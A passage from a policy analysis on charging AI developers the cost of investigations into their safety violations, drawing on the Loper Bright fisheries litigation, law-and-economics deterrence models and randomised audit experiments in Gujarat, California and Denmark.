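In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The case began over who should pay for inspections at sea. Federal law allows the National Marine Fisheries Service to put observers on fishing boats to record what they catch. In 2020 the service began requiring some herring boats to pay their monitors' wages and travel, at an estimated $710 a day. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), written by the fishing companies' lead lawyer, puts the possible cost at a fifth of a boat's take-home pay.

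The statute provides for payment by the industry in three circumstances, such as for foreign vessels, but none covers Atlantic herring boats. The companies argued that Congress had therefore not given the agency power to charge them. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, acknowledged that the act might not settle the question but accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) removed the basis for that ruling. The justices sent the case back, along with a companion case from Rhode Island, without deciding whether the boats had to pay.

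The government won again in July 2025, when Judge William Smith, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, upheld the Rhode Island boat owners' duty to pay, this time on his own reading of the statute. He started from the usual assumption that businesses bear the cost of complying with valid rules. He noted that the act penalises boat owners who fail to pay for observers, which would make little sense if Congress had never expected owners to pay. He also relied on the agency's power to adopt measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery. The companies appealed. The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile put the other case on hold, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026).

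By then the agency no longer wanted the programme. Its head, Eugenio Piñeiro Soler, asked the regional fishery council on 1 May 2026 to consider withdrawing the rule, in a letter circulated with the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026). The agency had announced in November 2022 that it would suspend the programme because it could not afford its share of the work, which included training monitors and processing their data. The programme never reached its target of covering half of all trips. During the two years it partly operated, the agency reimbursed every participating boat in full, so the herring fleet ultimately did not bear the cost it had challenged at the Supreme Court.

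The New England Fishery Management Council had chosen in April not to reopen the rule (*NEFMC April Meeting Summary*, 2026). It put the agency's new request on its June agenda (*NEFMC Agenda June 23-25 2026 Mystic*, 2026). Piñeiro Soler wrote that the Secretary of Commerce could begin withdrawing the rule if the council did not. Both appeals were still pending at the time of the letter, and withdrawal might end them before either court decided who was right.

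The monitor payments resemble the auditee-pays model more than a cost charge, because a boat's owner pays whether or not the boat breaks a rule. Smith's reasoning would therefore help a regulator that told AI developers to hire auditors, but it would be less help to one that wanted to bill developers for the time of its own officials. That time is a government expense, and the assumption that businesses pay for their own compliance does not obviously cover it. Even with the monitors, a few words about payment in the original statute would have spared the agency most of six years of litigation.

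### Making the accuser pay

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the state that requests an inspection may have to pay. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. If the inspection goes ahead and the council concludes that the requesting state abused its right, the council must consider under Article IX whether that state should bear any of the cost.

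No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the cost rule went untested in practice. The threat of a bill is unlikely to be the main reason states made no requests, because a state that wrongly accuses another faces much larger political risks.

A similar rule would make sense if an AI law or treaty let outsiders trigger an inspection. Without it, a developer might accuse a rival just before a major release, forcing the rival to spend weeks answering inspectors while the public paid $5 million for the inspection. But the accuser should pay only if it abused the right, not whenever inspectors find nothing, because hidden capabilities are hard to confirm and an honest informant who feared a bill would probably keep quiet. A legislature could exempt employees altogether, since few could pay even a small part of the cost and they are often the only people who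 know what happened.

### Drafting a cost charge for AI

Legislators in New York and Illinois should amend their acts to state that a developer in violation owes the reasonable cost of the investigation, in addition to any fine and its share of the levy. The existing penalty provisions mention "costs", but a regulator that relied on that word alone to send a $5 million bill would invite a dispute like the one the fisheries agency had.

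Because many cases end in a settlement, the law should define carefully when a developer has to pay. If a developer has to pay only after a court finds a violation, it can avoid the charge by settling without admitting anything. But if every settlement carries the charge, a developer that did nothing wrong may refuse to settle. The simplest answer is to entitle the regulator to charge only after a finding of violation, and to let the two sides agree on costs in a settlement.

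The statute should also define the recoverable costs. For AI, they would include staff time, outside experts and the computing power that the state paid for. They should exclude the adjudicator's pay, for the reason given in *Zuckerman*, and anything the developer supplied free, as OpenAI did when it gave METR computing credits. A cap would make the charge more predictable. Georgia and Kansas capped the costs charged to pharmacists at $25,000, according to Kennard's survey of state laws, though a cap for AI would have to be far higher to recover much.

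Investigators would have to record their costs separately for each alleged violation, because some allegations may fail. For example, a state spends $5 million on a case with three allegations and proves one. It records $2.8 million for the proven violation, $1.7 million for the other two and $500,000 for the hearing. The charge should start at $2.8 million. The court could then reduce it if the developer had an arguable, good-faith defence, or if the violation was too minor to justify such a large investigation. If the state had recorded only the total, the developer could plausibly argue that most of the $5 million was spent on the failed allegations.

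Payment should be due only once the finding is final, or the statute should guarantee a refund with interest if the developer wins on appeal. After AT&T and Verizon's experience, a developer's lawyers will want to know, in writing, whether a bill is an order or only a demand.

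## What economic theory says a cost charge can deter

Even a lawful, well-drafted cost charge will deter little if developers rarely have to pay it. Economists have studied the same problem in burglary, pollution and tax evasion since the 1960s, and their basic model applies to AI developers with few changes.

### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a developer could gain an amount g by skipping a safety test it promised in its own framework. This gain includes the money saved on the test and any extra revenue from releasing the model sooner.

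The regulator audits the developer with probability a. If the developer skipped the test, the audit uncovers this with probability d (the detection probability), and the finding survives a challenge with probability s (the survival probability). If the finding stands, the developer pays a fine F and a cost charge K. Skipping the test therefore costs the developer a × d × s × (F + K) on average.

A developer that runs the test may also have to pay, because auditors make mistakes. Let e be the chance that an audit of a compliant developer produces a false finding that the developer cannot overturn. Complying then costs ae(F + K) on average. The penalties discourage a violation only to the extent that violators pay more than compliant developers do. A developer that cares about nothing but its average profit will therefore comply if

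a(ds − e)(F + K) ≥ g.

In an illustrative case, the regulator audits every developer (a = 1), an audit finds half of all violations (d = 0.5), 60 per cent of findings survive a challenge (s = 0.6), and 2 per cent of audits of compliant developers end in a false finding (e = 0.02). The fine is $1 million and the cost charge is $5 million. Then ds − e is 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, and the expected extra payment for violating is 0.28 × $6 million, or $1.68 million. Without the cost charge it would be $280,000.

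A developer that could save $1 million by skipping the test would skip it if it faced only the fine, but would run it if it also faced the charge. A developer that expects to gain $50 million by releasing a model a few weeks early would do so despite both. Deterring it would take a fine and charge totaling about $179 million, and nearly all of that would have to come from the fine because the charge cannot exceed what the regulator spent.

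The table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected extra payment for violating | Fine plus charge needed to deter a $50m gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.68m | $179m |
| The regulator audits one developer in four | $0.42m | $714m |
| An audit finds 90% of violations | $3.12m | $96m |
| 90% of findings survive a challenge | $2.58m | $116m |
| 10% of audits of compliant developers end in a false finding | $1.20m | $250m |
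| An audit finds 5% of violations | $0.06m | $5bn |

The last row is the most worrying because a hidden capability may be about that hard to find. If the detection probability fell a little further, to about 3.3 per cent, a violator would be no more likely to pay than a compliant developer. No fine or charge of any size would then give a developer a reason to comply. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives the same relationship in a general model. Punishing one more innocent party per hundred examinations weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting off one more guilty party.

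The model leaves out several factors that affect compliance. A developer publicly found in violation may lose customers and staff, which would add to deterrence. Some developers would run the test even if nobody checked, although putting a price on violations might weaken their sense of duty.

### How much of the cost belongs in the charge

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. He asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given that catching offenders costs money. Becker concluded that if the authorities convict every offender, the fine should equal the harm done by one more offence plus the cost of catching and convicting one more offender. The basic economic argument for a cost charge is that offenders should take into account both the harm they do to victims and the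 expense they impose on the public budget.

But a fine should not include every enforcement cost. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate fixed costs, such as testing the water in a lake, from variable costs, such as prosecuting a polluter. The agency pays for the water tests whether or not anyone pollutes, so the fine should leave them out. In one of their examples, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The best fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000. On average, the polluter pays $11,500, which covers the harm and the state's average cost of $1,500 for imposing the fine.

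A routine yearly audit, like the water tests, costs about the same whether or not the developer has broken a rule, so on this reasoning a levy should pay for it. The charge to a violator should cover only the work that the violation caused, such as the follow-up investigation and the court case. The EU's food-safety law comes close to this by billing a business only for the extra checks after a breach. This argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the cap on fines may be well below the best total penalty. If so, billing a violator for the routine audit too would bring the total closer to the right level, even though the violation did not cause that cost.

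Polinsky and Shavell also show that the charge must exceed the state's actual cost when some cases fail. Each cost should be divided by the chance, at the moment the state incurs it, that the violator will end up paying. An agency that spends $1,000 on each case, wins a third of them and then spends $500 collecting each fine should add $3,500 to the fine, which is three times $1,000 plus $500.

Suppose an AI developer skips a test, creating a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $1 million. With the probabilities used above, a violator pays 30 per cent of the time, so the penalty should include $3.33 million for the harm. If the regulator spends $5 million investigating after an audit finds a problem, and 60 per cent of findings survive, the penalty should include another $8.33 million for the investigation. The total is about $11.7 million, before allowing for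 false findings and the cost of collection, and most of it reflects enforcement costs rather than expected harm.

A statute that allows a regulator to recover only the reasonable cost of an investigation would not let it bill $8.33 million for $5 million of work. Legislators could add the remaining $3.33 million to the fine, which a court would expect to be partly punitive.

This kind of calculation aims to make violators pay for the harm they cause, not to stop every violation. A developer that gained $50 million by creating $1 million of expected harm would pay and continue, and in Becker's framework society would be better off. Few legislators would accept that for catastrophic risks, with good reason, because nobody can estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster well enough to price it. If they want developers to comply regardless, the expected penalty has to exceed the developer's gain,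 as in the condition above.

### Why violators cannot fund the regulator

The same probabilities determine how much a regulator recovers. If a share v of audited developers are in violation and each audit costs c, the regulator recovers on average a fraction vdsK/c of its spending on audits. If one audited developer in ten is in violation and the charge equals the cost of the audit, that fraction is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. A regulator that spent $40 million auditing eight developers would recover $1.2 million in an average year.

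False findings would also bring in money. Nine in ten developers comply, and 2 per cent of their audits end in a false finding, so compliant developers would repay another 1.8 per cent of the spending, which is more than a third of the income from the charge.

For genuine violators to cover the whole cost of the audits, the charge would have to be about 33 times the cost of an audit, or $167 million for a $5 million audit. That would no longer be a cost charge in any ordinary sense. A $167 million charge plus a $1 million fine would also deter any violation worth less than about $47 million, so the share of violators would fall, and so would the income from the charge. If every developer complied, the regulator would recover nothing from violators and would still have to pay for the audits that kept developers compliant.

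Some agencies collect much more than they spend. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 1985 the US Internal Revenue Service spent $235 on the average audit of a person earning between $25,000 and $50,000, and raised $678 in additional tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission spent $46.6 million fighting fraud in 1989, an unusually good year, and obtained $482.7 million in penalties and surrendered profits. These agencies collect unpaid tax or illegal profits, which can be far larger than the cost of finding them. A developer that skips a safety test owes the state no such sum. Even if an AI regulator could legally confiscate a $50 million gain from every violator it caught, it would collect an average of $1.5 million per audit, or 30 per cent of the audit's cost.

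### When the regulator chooses whom to audit

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of an audit, which fits Illinois, where the law requires yearly audits. But an Attorney General can choose which developers to investigate, and will not want to spend $5 million on one that is probably complying. Developers know this, and are more tempted to break the rules when they expect no investigation. Economists call this kind of problem an inspection game.

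Suppose the regulator values an established violation at B, in safety for the public and credit for itself, and keeps the cost charge. If a share v of developers violate, an audit brings in vds(B + K) on average and costs c. Were that return higher than the cost, the regulator would audit everyone and the developers would start complying. Were it lower, the regulator would audit nobody and the developers would start violating. The two sides reach an equilibrium only where the audit is just worth its cost, which happens when the violation rate is

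v = c / (ds(B + K)).

Suppose an audit costs $5 million, B is $50 million and ds is 0.3. Then a third of developers violate the rules without a cost charge, compared with 30 per cent when the charge is $5 million.

The fine and the developer's gain do not appear in this formula, but both affect how often the regulator audits. A developer is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of an audit is g/((ds − e)(F + K)). If the gain is $200,000, the regulator has to audit 71 per cent of the time without the charge but only 12 per cent of the time with it. The charge therefore saves an average of about $3 million per developer on audits but barely reduces the number of violations. This is a common result in inspection games, because the regulator responds to higher penalties by auditing less.

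The charge makes much more difference for somewhat larger gains. If a developer stands to gain $1 million, the $1 million fine alone does not deter it even when an audit is certain, so it always violates. With the charge added, the developer would comply if an audit were certain, and its violation rate falls from 100 per cent to 30 per cent. If the gain exceeds $1.68 million, the developer always violates, with or without the charge.

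The regulator could do better by binding itself to audit every developer. No developer who stood to gain less than $1.68 million from a violation would then commit one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study institutions that make this kind of commitment, such as lenders that announce how often they will verify applicants' claims. A regulator would find the commitment hard to keep on its own, because after a few years of audits that found nothing, its budget officers would ask why it was spending $40 million a year. A statute that requires the audits, as in Illinois, takes away the regulator's option to skip them, but it also means paying for every audit.

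Better detection helps even a regulator that makes no such commitment. If ds doubled to 0.6, the violation rate in the game would fall from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent. Halving the cost of an audit would have the same effect, provided the cheaper audit found as much.

### Can large fines replace good audits?

Becker's essay contains a famous argument for spending less on detection. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million fine deters them as well as a 50 per cent chance of a $20 million fine. Detection costs money and collecting a fine costs very little, so the state should catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Taken to its limit, the argument implies a near-zero chance of conviction and an enormous fine.

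The advice to raise fines is sound for the American states, where maximum fines are so low that a legislature could raise them many times over before reaching any of the difficulties below. The EU already has high maximum fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. At the probabilities used here, that means an expected extra payment of €168 million, more than enough to deter a €50 million gain. But this does not mean that regulators can manage with poor audits.

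A company's ability to pay limits how much a charge can deter it. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth and show that above a certain level of harm, even the highest possible fine deters too little. A penalty of $179 million would take more than a third of the yearly revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The $5 billion penalty needed when audits find only one violation in twenty would bankrupt most companies. A developer that is already failing is even harder to deter. If it has $20 million left, it can lose no more than that, so the expected extra payment is at most $5.6 million. It might also gain the most from a rushed release, because the release could save it. Once a fine exceeds the company's assets, adding a cost charge does not increase deterrence, but raising the chance of detection still does.

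Large fines also make hiding more worthwhile. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught, and concludes that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. A developer might, for example, keep fewer records of its tests or discuss alarming results only in conversation. Suppose such measures halved the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.25. They would save a violator an expected $900,000 with $6 million at stake, but about $27 million with $179 million at stake, and the developer could justify spending nearly that much on them. If hiding the violation cost only $10 million, the expected cost of violating would be about $33 million, so the fine would not deter a $50 million gain as intended.

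How much an AI developer can hide depends on who controls the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system to a business and decides both how easy the system is to audit and how much harm to prevent. A regulator needs evidence to penalise the seller, and that evidence comes from the system's records and the buyer's monitoring. A buyer that would find it expensive to switch suppliers gains little from monitoring, so it monitors less. The seller provides only the documentation it needs to make the sale.

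In one paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the seller does nothing. When switching is difficult and there are no independent audits, the seller reduces it to 37 per cent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The penalty is the same in all three cases, so the differences between them come entirely from better evidence.

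But the example weakens Becker's argument less than it seems to, because by the same equations, a penalty about 3.3 times as large would also eliminate the harm, without independent audits or easier switching. The larger penalty works because the minimum documentation rule stops the seller from making its system harder to audit when penalties rise. A legislature cannot rely on a larger penalty where developers can destroy the relevant evidence or avoid creating it.

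Heavy penalties may also make findings less likely to survive. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries might refuse to convict if the punishment seemed too severe. An official who would readily uphold a $6 million penalty for a misleading description of a safety test may look for reasons to reject a $179 million one. If the survival probability fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected extra payment at $179 million would drop from $50 million to about $23 million. Halving the detection probability would reduce deterrence by the same amount.

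The most serious problem is the cost to innocent developers, because auditors in this field are still learning what to look for. With a penalty of $179 million and a 2 per cent chance of a false finding, a compliant developer faces an expected loss of about $3.6 million at each audit. A policy of fewer convictions and bigger fines could make this worse, depending on how the regulator saves its money.

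If the regulator audits a tenth as often and makes the penalty ten times as large, a compliant developer faces a false finding a tenth as often. Its average loss stays at $3.6 million, although it now runs a small risk of losing $1.8 billion. If the regulator instead audits everyone but uses cheap audits that find 10 per cent of violations and produce just as many false findings, deterring a $50 million gain would require a penalty of $1.25 billion. A compliant developer would then expect to lose $25 million at each audit. A regulator that has to save money should therefore do fewer audits rather than lower their quality.

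In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people who consider faking a claim respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if the lender catches the fake. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40 per cent chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

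A higher penalty could have produced the same change in behaviour. But an institution that bears no harm from its own false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while one that counts the harm to honest applicants prefers lighter penalties and more detection. Another finding is that more auditing is not always better. The best amount is just enough to make faking unattractive, because any further audits only produce more false accusations.

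A company whose managers hate large losses will suffer more from a small chance of a huge penalty than from a certain penalty of the same average amount. Some offenders would be too expensive to deter, so they bear the risk of a fine. Kaplow (1992), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, concludes that the state may therefore do well to enforce the law more strictly than deterrence alone would justify, because fewer people would then offend and bear that risk.

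Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. He infers that these offenders liked taking risks. It is hard to say whether the finding applies to AI companies, which employ lawyers to estimate both the chance and the penalty.

### Paying for a longer dispute

When an auditor reports a violation, the developer can accept the finding or contest it. A cost charge affects this choice in two opposing ways.

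Suppose the fine is $1 million and the regulator has already spent $4 million on the case. A developer that accepts the finding pays both, or $5 million. A developer that fights it spends $500,000 on lawyers and pays nothing else if it wins. If the regulator cannot charge for the cost of the dispute, fighting is worthwhile for any developer with more than a 10 per cent chance of winning, because a 10 per cent chance of avoiding $5 million is worth $500,000.

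Now let the charge grow as the dispute goes on. If the dispute costs the regulator another $1 million and a losing developer has to pay that too, fighting is worthwhile only with more than a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the dispute costs $3 million, the developer needs a chance of about 44 per cent. In general, with legal costs L, charges K₀ for the work before the dispute and K₁ for the dispute, the developer fights if its chance of winning exceeds

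(L + K₁) / (F + K₀ + K₁).

Raising K₁ discourages disputes, while raising the fine or K₀ encourages them. So the costs from before the formal charges, which the court in the chiropractor's case did not object to, give the accused a stronger reason to ask for a hearing. With a fine of $50 million instead of $1 million, a developer would fight a $3 million dispute if its chance of winning were above about 6 per cent.

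With a survival probability of 0.6, a guilty developer wins 40 per cent of the time. If disputing a finding adds nothing to its bill, the developer fights, and the finding costs it $3.5 million on average, including lawyers. If the dispute would add $3 million, the developer gives in and pays the full $5 million. A charge that grows with the dispute therefore strengthens deterrence and saves the regulator the expense of a hearing.

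An innocent developer with clear records might win 90 per cent of the time. It fights in either case, and the growing charge raises its average cost from $1 million to only $1.3 million. When the evidence is this good, a charge for the dispute separates the innocent from the guilty quite well.

But many disputes about AI will involve weaker evidence. If the developer promised "appropriate" testing in its framework, or if experts disagree about whether a model has a dangerous capability, an innocent developer may have the same 40 per cent chance of winning as a guilty one. It would then also give in and pay $5 million for a violation it did not commit. Both s and e rise in the deterrence condition, and the benefit of catching more violators may disappear. Exempting developers with an honest, arguable defence from paying for the dispute would protect innocent developers here, but it would also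 restore guilty developers' reason to fight.

A charge based on the regulator's costs also does little to deter deliberate delay. Suppose a developer is in a dispute with the regulator over a model that earns $2 million a week and that it would have to withdraw if it lost. If the dispute costs the regulator $100,000 a week, the developer would gain from prolonging it for another year even if it had to pay those costs. Only an order to stop using the model during the dispute, or a fine that grows with the revenue, would remove the incentive.

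### Rewarding developers that confess

A regulator can avoid much of the expense of detection if violators report themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, anyone who confesses pays a penalty equal to, or slightly below, what they would expect to pay on average by staying silent. Violators then confess, the law deters as many people as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating those who have confessed. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

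In the running example, a violator that stays silent has a 30 per cent chance of paying $6 million, so it expects to pay $1.8 million. It should confess if the penalty for doing so is certain and below that amount. Without the cost charge, a silent violator would expect to pay only $300,000, so the regulator would have to offer developers that confess a fine of less than a third of the maximum.

A cost charge creates part of this reward automatically, because a developer that explains what it did leaves less to investigate. If checking a confession costs $200,000, the developer would pay the full $1 million fine plus a $200,000 charge, still much less than $1.8 million. The regulator would get the confession without reducing the fine.

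Using a cost charge to encourage confessions weakens deterrence. A developer that plans to violate and then confess expects to pay $1.2 million, compared with $120,000 for a compliant developer at risk of a false finding. Violating therefore adds $1.08 million to its expected costs, down from $1.68 million. To keep deterrence at the old level, the regulator would have to collect $1.8 million from developers that confess, but a $1 million limit on the fine prevents this. Legislators who add a cost charge for this purpose should therefore raise the fine too.

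Confessions also save less when the regulator would have done the work anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police officers watching a road. Even if some drivers announced that they planned to speed, the police would still need as many officers to catch the others. Similarly, a developer's confession might spare the regulator a follow-up investigation, but a yearly audit required by law would still go ahead.

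In Kaplow and Shavell's model every guilty party confesses, so when audits produce false findings, everyone the authority later punishes for staying silent is innocent. The authority must still punish them, because otherwise the guilty would have no reason to confess. In practice some silent developers will be guilty. A company may not know that one of its teams skipped a test, or it may fear that a confession will lead to customer lawsuits, which would cost far more than the regulator's penalty.

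A developer might also confess to something trivial to avoid scrutiny of something serious, such as admitting that it filed a form late while concealing a dangerous capability. Kaplow and Shavell propose continuing to audit those who confess to minor violations, but less often than those who report no violation, and less often still as the confessed violation becomes more serious. Only a developer that has admitted to the worst kind of violation should escape further audits, because it has nothing worse to hide.

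## What randomised experiments show about audits and charges

The probabilities in the previous section were made up, but researchers have tested how real companies and taxpayers respond to audits. They choose at random who gets an audit, or who gets a different kind. If the groups then behave differently, the audit is probably the reason. None of the experiments below involved an AI company or billed violators for the cost of an investigation. But such a charge can deter only if auditors report what they find and companies care about being found out, and the experiments test both conditions.

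### Who hires the auditor

The most relevant experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as large AI developers will in Illinois. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could lose them for filing a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

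*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different audit system in a sample of 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half or so of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

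Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

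The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. Better auditors were therefore not the main reason for the improvement.

These results imply a rough detection probability. Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were truly over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 per cent as over. If they reported no false violations, they caught about 35 per cent of the real ones. The same calculation for the new system gives about 86 per cent. In the previous section's illustrative case, moving from 35 to 86 per cent would raise the expected extra payment for violating from $1.1 million to about $3 million, with no increase in the fine or the cost charge.

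Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

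Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator penalised them most. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over. Honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that already had reason to fear the regulator, and an AI developer that faces at most a $1 million fine for a first violation has less reason to.

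### What carries over from Gujarat

The researchers introduced their changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But this is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed too. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Plants that choose their own auditors can still look for a lenient one even if the auditors are paid from a central pool, and a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody re-checks the readings.

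This is a reason to be careful with proposals to have a regulator either choose AI auditors or pay them from a central fund, but not both. The experiment supports doing both and re-checking the auditors' work. It doesn't show where the money should come from, since the researchers raised it themselves. A levy or general taxation could presumably finance the same kind of fund.

Re-checking audits will be harder for AI. A college could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney a week or two later and expect a similar reading. An AI regulator could similarly rerun a named test on a saved copy of a model, or check whether a manager approved a release. But if one auditor thinks a developer's testing was "appropriate" and another disagrees, a re-check does not show who is right.

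Gujarat also had more auditors, with 42 audit firms in the first year. A state with only three or four qualified AI auditors would often randomly assign the one that the developer would have chosen anyway. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI developer. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

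The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator issued new rules in January 2015 that include random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the experiment prompted the reform. Two years was too short to show whether auditors would stay honest under the new system, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with them.

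### Why more inspections changed little in Gujarat

The same four economists ran a second experiment alongside the first, on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and allocated the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. The random visits went to plants of every kind and found fewer extreme violators. Since the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations, many of the extra visits could lead to little more than a warning.

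Duflo and colleagues estimate, using simulations based on the experiment, that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. They also conclude that the regulator knew too little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. These estimates depend on their model of how plants and the regulator behave, so they are less certain than the experimental result.

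Targeting matters less when there are only eight large frontier developers, because a regulator can visit them all, though it would still have to choose which models and promises to examine at each one. More importantly for AI, extra audits do little when the penalty is small. In the illustrative case with a $1 million fine and no cost charge, auditing half the developers each year instead of a quarter raises the expected extra payment from $70,000 to $140,000. Neither amount would deter a developer that could save $1 million by skipping a test.

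### Workplace safety in California

Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not picked. Levine told Congress that inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and their sales did not measurably change, though the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 8 per cent.

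The study was not a full experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

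A later study of OSHA, the federal regulator, makes the result more convincing. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) examined a programme that allocated some inspections at random. They found that each inspection led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next five years. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

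It isn't obvious why random inspections did so much more in the United States than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that many of the Gujarat plants were already getting regular visits, and a company probably learns more from its first inspection than from its third. Levine also points out that firms may have improved because the inspector gave them information or got them thinking about safety, and not only because they had to correct a violation. If much of the benefit comes from advice, billing for inspectors' time could reduce that benefit, because a developer that expects to pay for every hour will want the inspectors to leave quickly and may not ask them for help.

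The study measured what happened to firms after an inspection, but not whether the threat of inspection made other firms safer. A cost charge is supposed to strengthen that threat.

Employers must keep their own injury records, and inspectors often tell them to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using insurance claims instead. Anyone who evaluates AI audits will face the same problem, because a developer might report more safety incidents after its first audit simply because it has started recording them properly. No study could count the catastrophes that an audit prevented, because they are too rare.

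### Danish taxpayers and outside information

A Danish experiment on more than 40,000 individual taxpayers directly measured the effect of threatening an audit (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

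People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year, presumably because they now thought they were more likely to be caught. Letters warning of a possible audit also raised declared income, and Kleven and colleagues found a bigger effect when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. This is good evidence that people respond to the probability of an audit even when the penalty stays the same.

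Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority, so a taxpayer who leaves them out is easily caught. According to the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3 per cent of such income but on 37 per cent of the income that they alone reported. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income. Out of every 100,000 kroner, then, people hid about 285 of the 95,000 that third parties reported and about 1,850 of the other 5,000, so that 5,000 accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

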